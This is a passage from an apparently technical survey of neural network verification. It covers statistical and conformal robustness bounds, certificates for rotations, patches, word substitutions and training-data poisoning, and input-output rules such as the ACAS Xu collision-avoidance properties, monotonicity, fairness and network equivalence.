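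*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of a street scene or a medical scan. A separate certificate for each pixel would be of little use. If each of 100,000 certificates had an error probability of 0.001, the standard bound on the chance that any of them is wrong would be the sum of these probabilities, 100, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Conformal prediction needs only one measurement per altered picture, of how far the outputs stray from a reference region, so a single guarantee covers all pixels together.

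Hashemi and colleagues get a closely fitting region by running the network on one batch of randomly altered pictures and taking the smallest convex region that contains the outputs. They then use fresh alterations to determine how much the region must grow. An earlier version trained a small substitute network instead, and ran out of time and memory when the whole picture could change.

A batch of measurements can be unrepresentative, so the guarantee comes with a stated confidence that at least a share 1 − r of further alterations will stay inside the region. If the region contains all m measurements, that confidence is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. This is the same calculation as for draws without a failure, so 10,000 alterations again give r = 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. Hashemi and colleagues draw the altered pictures at random from a chosen distribution, although they call them "adversarial",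 and an attacker can deliberately pick from the remaining 0.03 percent.

### From test pictures to new pictures

The same statistics apply to certified accuracy. The best interval-trained network for CIFAR-10 in the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent on 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 2/255. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test pictures,

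true share ≥ measured share − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. At 95 percent confidence, the network will correctly classify at least 64.8 percent of new pictures from the same source, with a proof of robustness for each. This result combines both kinds of guarantee, since the proof covers every alteration of a certified picture within the radius, including an attacker's, while the 64.8 percent is an average over pictures that nobody has selected to cause errors.

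The calculation is valid only if the developers did not use the test pictures to choose the network. Suppose they train 100 networks and publish the one with the best test result. The bound then has to hold for all 100 at once, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ). The allowance grows from 1.22 to 1.95 percentage points, and the guaranteed share falls to 64.1 percent. Developers often tune on test pictures, so the 64.8 percent figure is probably somewhat too high.

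### Generalisation bounds and their formal proofs

Training chooses among far more than 100 networks. A generalisation bound limits the gap between performance on the training data and on new data for every function that training could have chosen. With n training examples and a loss between −b and b, a standard bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every function in the class is at most

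2R + b · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class. Computing it involves giving each training example a random sign, plus or minus, and finding the function in the class whose losses best match the signs. R is the average strength of that match over many random draws of the signs. A class that can match random signs can fit noise, so its good performance on training data proves little.

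With 50,000 examples, b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is only 0.011, but the first can be much larger. If a network is flexible enough to get any chosen subset of the training pictures right and the rest wrong, it can err on exactly the pictures with a plus sign, about half of them. R is then about ½, and the bound allows a gap of 1, so it does not rule out a network that is perfect in training and always wrong afterwards. Goodfellow and Papernot's complaint that such guarantees are too conservative for engineers applies fully to large networks. A separate test set gives a far better bound with much less effort.

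Machine-checked versions of these theorems exist, though for simpler settings. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) used the proof assistant Lean to prove one for a classifier with a single threshold, such as a blood test that reports a disease when the level of some protein is at most t. The learning algorithm sets t to the highest level among the ill patients in its training data. If the number of patients in the training data, n, is at least ln δ / ln(1 − r) − 1, the error rate is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. For r = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, this requires 298 patients.

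The proof is short enough for the first pages of a textbook, but all three textbooks consulted either get it wrong or leave out the hardest step. Two of them choose an interval below t with probability exactly r, but such an interval may not exist. For example, if every patient's level is either 0 or 1, each with probability one half, no interval has a probability of 25 percent. The theorem is still true, and the proof can be repaired.

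In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart checked a generalisation bound for neural networks in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, point out that the bound allows only finitely many parameter settings. Networks stored on a computer meet this condition, because each weight has a fixed number of bits. But the bound weakens as the number of possible settings grows. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, and replacing the 100 candidate networks above with that number gives an allowance of 33 percentage points with 50,000 examples. With a million such weights, the allowance exceeds 100 points.

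Sonoda and colleagues proved the Rademacher bound itself in Lean, including for classes with a continuous range of parameters. They had to state when the largest gap over uncountably many functions has a well-defined probability, a condition textbooks usually leave implicit. They applied the theorem to linear predictors. The proof makes the reasoning certain, but no proof assistant can check whether the training examples are independent draws from the source that matters.

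One branch of learning theory avoids that assumption by counting mistakes instead of estimating rates. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, consider an alarm that should sound when a reading falls within some unknown interval. An adversary chooses each reading, and the learner guesses whether the alarm should sound, then hears the right answer. With 1,000 possible readings, their formula, which they also checked in Lean, shows that the best learner makes at most 18 mistakes, however many guesses it makes. This bound holds only if the readings that should trigger the alarm do form an interval.

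### When the source of inputs changes

All the sampling bounds in this section assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. If the source changes by a limited amount, the bounds can be adjusted, and the adjustment depends on how one measures the change.

The total variation distance between two sources is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs. If this distance is at most t, moving from one source to the other raises the failure rate by at most t. For example, if the failure rate was 0.03 percent and t is 1 percent, the new rate is at most 1.03 percent. This bound suits changes that affect few pictures, such as snow on one day in a hundred. If no set of inputs becomes more than k times as probable, the new failure rate is at most k times the old one.

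Neither measure is useful when every picture changes slightly. If a new camera makes every picture brighter by 1/255, the distributions of old and new pictures may hardly overlap, and the total variation distance can be close to 1. Certified robustness can still guarantee accuracy in this case. If a network correctly classifies 64.8 percent of the old pictures with a certificate at radius 2/255, it will also correctly classify at least 64.8 percent of the new ones, as long as no picture changes by more than 2/255 and the labels stay the same. If instead only the average change is limited, to 0.2/255, at most a tenth of the pictures can change by more than 2/255, so the guaranteed accuracy is 54.8 percent.

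In practice, the limit on how much the source changes is usually a guess, because estimating the total variation distance would require comparing how often the same pictures appear in both sources, and hardly any photograph appears twice. It is safer to label a fresh random sample from time to time after deployment, which renews the guarantee for the source as it is at that time.

### The case for statistical guarantees

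Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that statistical guarantees are the most that anyone can achieve for systems with learned components. The form they propose is

P( error rate ≤ r ) > 1 − δ,

where the error rate refers to the inputs that the system meets in operation. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software, who have a specification, can aim for a program that may well be free of faults. The failures of classifiers are too easy to find for anyone to hope for that, and formal verification cannot remove the uncertainty about the environment. Safety engineers are used to failure rates anyway. The standard IEC 61508 sets limits on the probability that a system fails when it is called upon.

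Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to reach the required rate by itself. They would add a monitor that records the network's internal features for past decisions, groups similar cases and encloses each group in a box marked good or bad. The monitor accepts new decisions that fall in a good box and rejects those that fall in a bad one. If a good box contains 300 past decisions, all of them right, the error rate inside it is at most about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. That holds only if the 300 cases had no influence on where the box lies, so the boxes and the counts should come from separate data. They leave combining the guarantees for single boxes into one for the whole system to future work.

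The usual objection to these bounds is that nobody knows the distribution of inputs in deployment. Mangal and colleagues accept that this is usually true and suggest using a standard distribution instead. Boetius and colleagues fitted a distribution to the census data, so their proofs about income predictions hold with certainty for the fitted model but only approximately for the population. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for cases where the distribution of alterations is unknown.

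Bounding how often a classifier fails requires samples from the distribution of inputs it will meet, but not a formula for that distribution. A factory can photograph 10,000 parts from its own conveyor belt, and the resulting bound applies to that belt for as long as the parts and the lighting stay the same. Such a bound is much harder to justify for a car, which will meet roads, weather and vehicles that were not there when the developers collected their sample. Bensalem and colleagues cite this open and changing environment as a reason deterministic guarantees are infeasible, but it undermines statistical guarantees just as much.

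## Rotations, patches, word changes and altered training data

Engineers can describe some of the changes that will affect a car camera's pictures, such as a slight tilt of the camera or a sticker on a stop sign, even if they cannot say how often each will occur. A useful certificate needs a perturbation set defined by the changes themselves, because they do not fit into a small box around a picture. A tilt of a few degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, which is an L∞ distance of 1, and a box with that radius contains every possible picture.

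### Rotations and camera movements

A rotated picture depends on the original and one number, the angle θ. To find the value of a pixel after rotation, a program turns the pixel's position back by θ and looks up the original picture's value there. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. If it falls three tenths of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to its neighbour with value 0.8, the result is 0.38. The perturbation set for all rotations of up to 10 degrees is a curve through the space of pictures.

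A verifier could enclose this curve by giving every pixel an interval, but it would lose the fact that all the pixels turn together. The box would include pictures whose top half has turned left and whose bottom half has turned right. A program called DeepG keeps the connection by bounding each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle:

Aθ + B ≤ pixel(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds the lower line for a pixel:

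1. Calculate the pixel's value at several sample angles, and find the line that stays below all these values but as close to them as possible on average.
2. Find a limit on how fast the gap between pixel and line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range of angles into short pieces, measure the gap in the middle of each, and use the limit to calculate how far the pixel could dip below the line elsewhere. Lower the line by the largest possible dip.

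Suppose a piece is half a degree wide, and the gap is 0.02 in the middle and changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Every angle in the piece is within a quarter of a degree of the middle, so the gap is always at least 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005. Lowering the line by 0.005 makes it valid for the whole piece.

DeepG solves a linear program for every pixel in step 1. Super-DeepG, the new program by Cohen and colleagues, uses the fact that the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up and be closer to all of them. It calculates the best line through each sample with a formula and keeps the best of these, for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. The lines then form an extra first layer of the network, and CROWN computes bounds for the whole network. Because the angle is the only input, its range is easy to split into parts that can be verified separately.

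The table shows results for the first 100 test pictures of each collection, so the percentages have margins of error of up to 10 points. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, which accounts for some of the difference in speed.

| Pictures and change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per picture | Super-DeepG, seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.4 |
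| Digits, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99 | 98 | 461 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 | 7.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | – | 18 | – | 3.7 |

The Tiny ImageNet network had no special training for rotations. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such training with deterministic certificates. Its verifier, FGV, made this possible by being at least 60 times as fast as earlier ones. FGV uses plain intervals and makes up for their looseness by splitting the range very finely. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for it, FGV certified 63 percent of 10,000 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees using 100,000 intervals per picture, while Super-DeepG needed 1,600 for the same result. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV never certified more than 23 percent, however finely it split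 the range.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, search for the worst combination of changes, such as rotation and scaling, by running the network on chosen combinations. This takes a few seconds per picture, even for ImageNet classifiers. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the larger ones tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. Such a search is guaranteed to have found the worst case only if something limits how fast the scores change between the combinations tried.

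The certificates cover pictures rotated by a formula, which differ from what a tilted camera records. The formula fills the area outside the original frame with black, so the rotated picture has black corners where a camera would show more of the scene. A certificate for rotation also does not cover a picture that is both rotated and slightly darker, unless the verifier included both changes.

Moving a camera sideways or forwards is harder to describe, because near objects shift more than distant ones and uncover whatever was behind them. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition, therefore starts from a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a room. A program projects the points onto images of 32 by 56 pixels for a small range of camera positions and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier has to prove that the classifier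 gives the correct label, out of 20, for every image whose pixel values stay within these limits.

The movements are as small as 0.00001 metres along one axis, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. A camera on a moving robot will shake by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifying a path of one centimetre would take 500 successful proofs, one for each box covering a hundredth of a millimetre on either side of its centre. The six refutations may not be real failures, because the box lets every pixel vary independently, so a counterexample can combine pixel values from different camera positions into a picture that no single position produces.

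### Changes described by a generator

No simple formula describes how snow changes a photograph, but developers with enough examples can train a generative model to imitate the change. The model takes the original picture and a short list of numbers, called latent variables, that control how the picture changes, and it outputs the altered picture.

Joining the generator to the classifier produces a single network. The original picture is fixed and only the latent variables vary, so an ordinary verifier can check whether the label stays correct for all their values within a given region.

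The distribution-shift benchmark in the competition covers handwritten digits, using a generator that has learned to slant them. Another network estimates the typical latent values for each digit, and the region to be verified is a ball around those values. Six verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. Unlike a counterexample in MetaRoom, each of these corresponds to a picture that the generator produces, so a person can look at it and judge whether the classifier was wrong.

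Slanting has an exact formula, and Super-DeepG can verify it without a generator. The benchmark is therefore useful mainly as a trial for changes that have no formula, where the guarantee depends on how accurately the generator models the change. If the generator produces only light snow, the proof does not cover heavy snow. If some latent values turn a 1 into a 7, the verifier may report a counterexample even though the classifier identified the altered digit correctly.

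*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses a generator even for rotations and shifts. On digits, the average width of a pixel's range of values was about 40 percent smaller than with DeepG, whose bounds provably contain every rotated picture. Part of this difference probably comes from DeepG's loose bounds, but a generator that omits some rotated pictures would also give narrower ranges.

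Developers can measure how much a generator omits. Suppose they collect 300 new pairs of photographs with and without snow, and in every case some permitted latent values reproduce the snowy picture to within 0.01 per pixel. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 percent confident that the generator comes this close for at least 99 percent of such pairs. If a verifier allowed an extra change of 0.01 per pixel after the generator, its proofs would cover those pictures too.

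A generator also allows a specification to refer to physical quantities instead of pixels. In another competition benchmark, a generator turns an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, its heading and two latent variables into a camera picture, which a second network uses to steer. The property to be proved concerns positions and steering commands. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances, but the results again cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

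### Patches

An attacker can put a sticker anywhere in a picture and give the pixels it covers any values. The usual perturbation set contains every picture that differs from the original only inside some m-by-m pixel square. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero with a square covering 2 percent of the picture.

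Their defence, which does not require verifying a network, trains a base classifier to recognise the object from a narrow vertical band of the picture, with the rest hidden. If bands that run past the right edge continue at the left, a picture 32 pixels wide has 32 bands of width 4, one starting at each column. The base classifier votes on every band, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

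Suppose a patch of width 5 covers columns 11 to 15. A band of width 4 contains at least one of these columns if it starts at any column from 8 to 15, so the patch overlaps 8 bands. In general, a patch of width m overlaps m + s − 1 bands of width s.

The votes from the other 24 bands cannot change. In the worst case, all 8 affected bands switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore guarantees the result, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is. A vote of 25 to 7 is enough, but at 24 to 8 the patch could force a tie, and the result would then depend on how the system breaks ties.

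This resembles Gaussian smoothing, but the system can run the base classifier on all 32 bands instead of a random sample, so the certificate has no sampling error. As with Gaussian smoothing, the certificate applies to the voting system, not the base classifier.

Levine and Feizi reported a certified accuracy of 57.6 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 83.8 percent on CIFAR-10 with patches of 5 by 5 pixels. An earlier method based on interval propagation had reached 30.3 and 47.8 percent. They reported 13.9 and 44.6 percent on ImageNet with patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

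They also tried square blocks instead of bands. A patch of width 5 touches only 64 of the 1,024 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, or 6 percent, compared with 25 percent of the bands. But the base classifier gets only 16 pixels from a block, compared with 128 from a band. It made fewer mistakes on bands, so they gave higher certified accuracy.

Vision transformers have since improved these results, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). They can recognise objects from parts of a picture with less computation and little loss of ordinary accuracy. The other main family of methods masks different parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch, and compares the resulting predictions.

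Certificates based on voting depend heavily on the assumed size and number of patches. Two patches of width 5 can touch 16 of the 32 bands. The leading class would then need a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible because each band casts only one vote. A strip one pixel high across the whole picture covers 32 pixels, only seven more than the square patch, but it touches every vertical band and can change every vote. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this objection for medical images, where flaws may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

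### Replaced words

Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the standard perturbation set for text gives each word a list of permitted replacements, including the word itself, and allows any combination of them. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

Running the classifier on every version would take too long, but interval propagation can cover them all at once. A text classifier first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its word vector. For every position in the sentence and every entry in the vector, the verifier finds the lowest and highest value among the permitted words. If the permitted words are "good", "great" and "fine", and their first entries are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the first interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7. As Albarghouthi explains, this requires going through the permitted words for each position only once. The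 verifier looks up 100 word vectors instead of running the classifier on 95 trillion sentences.

The intervals also contain many points that match no word, which can prevent a proof. This matters less when words with similar meanings have similar vectors.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each word had up to eight replacements, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places opposites far apart. A language model excluded replacements that made the text implausible. Half of the reviews had at least 10³¹ permitted versions.

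They extended interval bounds to softmax and to products, which attention needs, and trained classifiers to make the bounds tight. The best classifier had a certified accuracy of 74.2 percent on 1,000 reviews. An attack that searched for harmful replacements left its accuracy at 75.0 percent, so the certified figure was at most 0.8 points below the true robust accuracy. The attack took over three hours, while the certificates took five seconds. The same kind of network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.1 percent and fell to 7.9 percent under attack. In one review that called a film "worse than" another, changing "found" to "discovered" reversed this network's decision. Robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent.

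Giving all similar words the same vector would ensure that replacing one with another never mattered, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. This is because similarity forms chains, like the gradual change from cat to dog that made the plain definition of global robustness unworkable. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

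*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) points out that intervals become too wide to be useful in deep models such as BERT, a transformer from 2018. Smoothing works better for these models. *SAFER* (2020) classifies many copies of a text with words replaced at random and takes the most common answer. The causal-intervention paper uses another form of smoothing and reports certified accuracies of 76.5 percent on the same collection of film reviews and 90.6 percent on Yelp reviews.

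All these certificates depend on the lists of replacements. If a list contains a word that changes the meaning, the classifier has to ignore a difference that matters. If a list omits a suitable synonym, the certificate does not cover it. Adding "frankly" to the beginning of a review also takes it outside the perturbation set, which allows no insertions, deletions or changes of word order.

### Boxes around whole sentences

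The safeNLP benchmark covers freer rewording. In some of its sentences, a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A chatbot must recognise this question if the law requires it to identify itself. Other sentences are medical questions. The benchmark's developers produced variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They then used an existing network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a point with 30 coordinates, called its embedding.

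The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all variants of a sentence. A small classifier takes the embedding as input, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. The 2026 competition used these sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61 percent of the boxes.

Those counterexamples may not correspond to real sentences, so they do not show that the classifier misunderstands so many questions. The smallest box containing two variants of a sentence with embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may be far from the embedding of any sentence. In 30 dimensions, a box has over a billion corners. The embedding has no inverse, so nobody can turn a counterexample back into a sentence to see what it means.

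Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. They found that small balls around a single sentence are easy to verify but contain hardly any other sentences. Larger balls contain more but are harder to verify. Boxes built from variants did better on both measures. Rotating a box to fit the points more closely reduces the empty space further.

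A proof also covers only the small classifier and takes the embedding as given. When a user types a new question, the system can compute its embedding and check with 60 comparisons whether it lies in a verified box. If it does, the classifier is certain to assign the verified class. But the boxes may miss some paraphrases and include questions with other meanings.

The variants themselves can cause such errors. In one example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says that they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. The language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. A box that includes this variant requires the classifier to treat it as if it still asked that question. People can check the variants and remove bad ones, but they cannot inspect the rest of the box.

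### Altered training data

An attacker may also change the classifier itself by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. This threat is realistic when developers collect pictures from the web. The perturbation set now consists of training sets, and the distance between two of them is the number of examples in one but not the other. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change, while altering one counts as two because it removes the old version and inserts a new one.

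Verifying the training process directly would mean following every possible training set through millions of small updates. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid this by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one classifier on each part and counting the classifiers' votes. An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

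Suppose 70 classifiers vote "cat" and 20 vote "dog". Each change can move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 changes, "cat" still wins by at least 46 to 44. A 25th change could produce a tie at 45, which "cat" wins only if the tie-breaking rule favours it. The prediction therefore withstands 24 changes however ties are broken.

The proof requires that a change in one part leave the others unchanged. If the program dealt out examples in list order, inserting one at the top would move every other example to a different part. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each picture to a part using the sum of its pixel values, which depends only on that picture. They also sort each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so the same part always produces the same classifier.

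The user does not need the clean data. If the available training set differs from it by at most 24 examples, the prediction is the same as the one the clean data would have produced, though that prediction may still be wrong.

The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy was 50 percent. This means that for half of the test pictures, the system's answer was correct and would provably stay correct after that many changes.

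| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy (%) | Changes withstood for half of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each classifier less to learn from. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier trains on about 20 pictures and is right half of the time, yet their combined vote is right 93 percent of the time. CIFAR-10 pictures are too difficult to learn from so few examples. Nine changes are very few in a training set of 50,000, since an attacker who could insert one picture for every thousand would make 50.

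The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, half of this method's predictions withstood up to 392 changed labels, and its accuracy was 89.0 percent. The method assumes that the pictures themselves are unaltered, which is a strong assumption for pictures from the web.

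*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by splitting the training data into smaller parts and using each part to train several classifiers. Further changes to the voting scheme may help little. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over separate parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. The most promising improvement would then be classifiers that need less data.

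Voting also protects against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses poisoned examples to train the classifier to react to a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and later adds that trigger to a picture. If the winning answer for the picture with the square leads by enough votes, training on clean data would have produced the same answer. This protection assumes that the square would not fool a classifier trained on clean data. An attacker who can also design the square to mislead such a classifier is carrying out a patch attack, which the poisoning certificate does not cover.

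## Rules that relate inputs to outputs

A robustness certificate extends the label of a picture to altered versions of it. For some tasks, people know which outputs are acceptable over a whole range of inputs without a labelled example. For instance, a collision-avoidance system must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, whatever the exact distance and speeds. Such a rule is an ordinary precondition and postcondition, although it usually covers only a small part of the input space.

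### Ten rules for collision avoidance

The best-known rules of this kind are those for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether the table would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Its developers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

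A network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Unlike the classifiers described so far, the network gives the best advisory the *lowest* score.

Katz and colleagues wrote out ten rules for these networks as formulas. Property 3 requires that the advice not be "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Its precondition is a box:

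| Input | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees to either side) |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | at least 3.10 radians (π means the opposite direction) |
| Aircraft's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition of Property 3 is that some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". Verifiers for local robustness already handle a box of inputs and a linear condition on the scores, so they can check this property without new methods.

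The intervals in Property 3 cover fewer situations than its wording suggests. Headings run from −π to π, so intruders at 3.12 and −3.12 radians fly in almost the same direction, but the box contains only the first. The two aircraft also approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. Even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly change the aircraft's course in that time. A proof of Property 3 therefore rules out one absurd answer in an emergency, but it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes a benchmark that addresses this limitation by considering the network and the moving aircraft together.

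In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for 42 networks in 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. They left out the three networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least a minute. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, took 50 hours on a single network, and their attempt to verify Property 7 timed out. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all of these within 116 seconds per network. Newer hardware explains part of the speedup.

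A counterexample can reveal a fault in the network or in the rule. Property 8 requires one network to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. Reluplex found an input that violated this property. The network's output for that input also differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst advisory for a distant, much slower intruder. 35 of 36 networks violated it, but this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. The competition still uses Property 2, so these harmless violations should make up most of the 47 counterexamples that verifiers found in 2026.

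### Monotonicity

Some rules compare two inputs instead of prescribing an answer for one. A bank may require that a higher income never lower an applicant's credit score if everything else stays the same. In general, output j is monotonic in input i if, for all x and x′,

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ₖ = xₖ for every other input k, then fⱼ(x′) ≥ fⱼ(x).

It is easy to forget the condition that the other inputs stay the same. Boetius and Leue omit it from their formula for the decreasing version, so the other inputs can differ freely between the two runs. Only an output that depends on no input other than i can satisfy that formula. A verifier would correctly report that almost any useful network violates it, and the user might blame the network instead of the formula.

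Verifiers can prove monotonicity, meaning that a larger input gives a larger output, for networks of practical interest. One competition benchmark contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, networks that choose the quality of a video stream, and networks that locate records in a database. The rules limit the prediction error of all three kinds and require the first two to be monotonic as well. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark.

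### Fairness

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar outputs for similar people, from group fairness, which concerns the shares of each group that receive a given decision. If d measures how much two people differ in the respects that ought to matter, individual fairness can be written as

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

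Requiring a classifier to treat similar people similarly is global robustness with a different distance. As with global robustness, requiring the same *decision* for all similar people would generally give everyone the same decision. A narrower rule avoids this by requiring the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex.

Suppose a verifier proves that changing the protected attribute never moves a loan classifier's margin by more than 0.4. The attribute cannot affect the decision for anyone whose margin is more than 0.4 from zero, but it may affect borderline cases. Boetius and Leue argue that global proofs are feasible, citing earlier work that verified individual fairness over all inputs.

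If developers remove a protected attribute from the inputs, changing that attribute alone cannot change the classifier's output, so this rule needs no verification. The classifier may still be unfair, because a postcode may reveal much of the same information. Checking group fairness can expose such indirect effects, but it requires a distribution of applicants and methods for bounding probabilities.

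### Equivalence of two networks

A developer who compresses a network to fit on a small device may want to prove that the new network g behaves like the old network f. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two versions of this property. One limits the difference between the outputs,

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every permitted x,

and the other compares the predicted classes.

Requiring a network and its compressed version to assign the same class to every input is usually too strict. The two-class network used earlier has margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) and changes class at x = −0.25. If compression raised the margin by 0.01 everywhere, the boundary would move to −0.24, and the two networks would disagree about every input between those points. They would still satisfy the limit on outputs with ε = 0.01.

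The competition's taxiway benchmark compares a network with something simpler. Its developers approximated the steering network by linear formulas, each for a small region of positions and headings, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a fixed margin of the formula:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin.

α,β-CROWN proved this for 59 of the 60 regions and refuted it for one. Engineers can then analyse the aircraft's movement using the formulas for the 59 regions, as long as they allow for the margin.

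### Low confidence on irrelevant inputs

A classifier of animals ought not to be 99 percent sure that television static is a cat. For a set N of irrelevant inputs and a threshold τ, the rule is

maxᵢ softmaxᵢ(f(x)) ≤ τ for every x in N.

The two-class network satisfies this rule at every input with τ = 57 percent, because its margin always lies between −0.25 and 0.25. But this means its confidence is also at most 57 percent on relevant inputs. Ordinary ReLU networks usually cannot satisfy the rule if N extends without limit. Far enough from the origin in a given direction, no unit switches on or off, so every score is a linear function of the distance. Unless the highest scores grow at the same rate, the gap between them keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100 percent.

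Pixel values are bounded, so this argument does not apply to pictures. The difficulty with pictures is describing N, since no formula separates irrelevant pictures from relevant ones. A verifier could check a small box around one picture of static, but that check would not cover other kinds of noise. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that the network should never encounter in normal operation. That is reasonable for a camera on a factory line, but a classifier open to the public will receive whatever people upload.

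### A language for comparing runs

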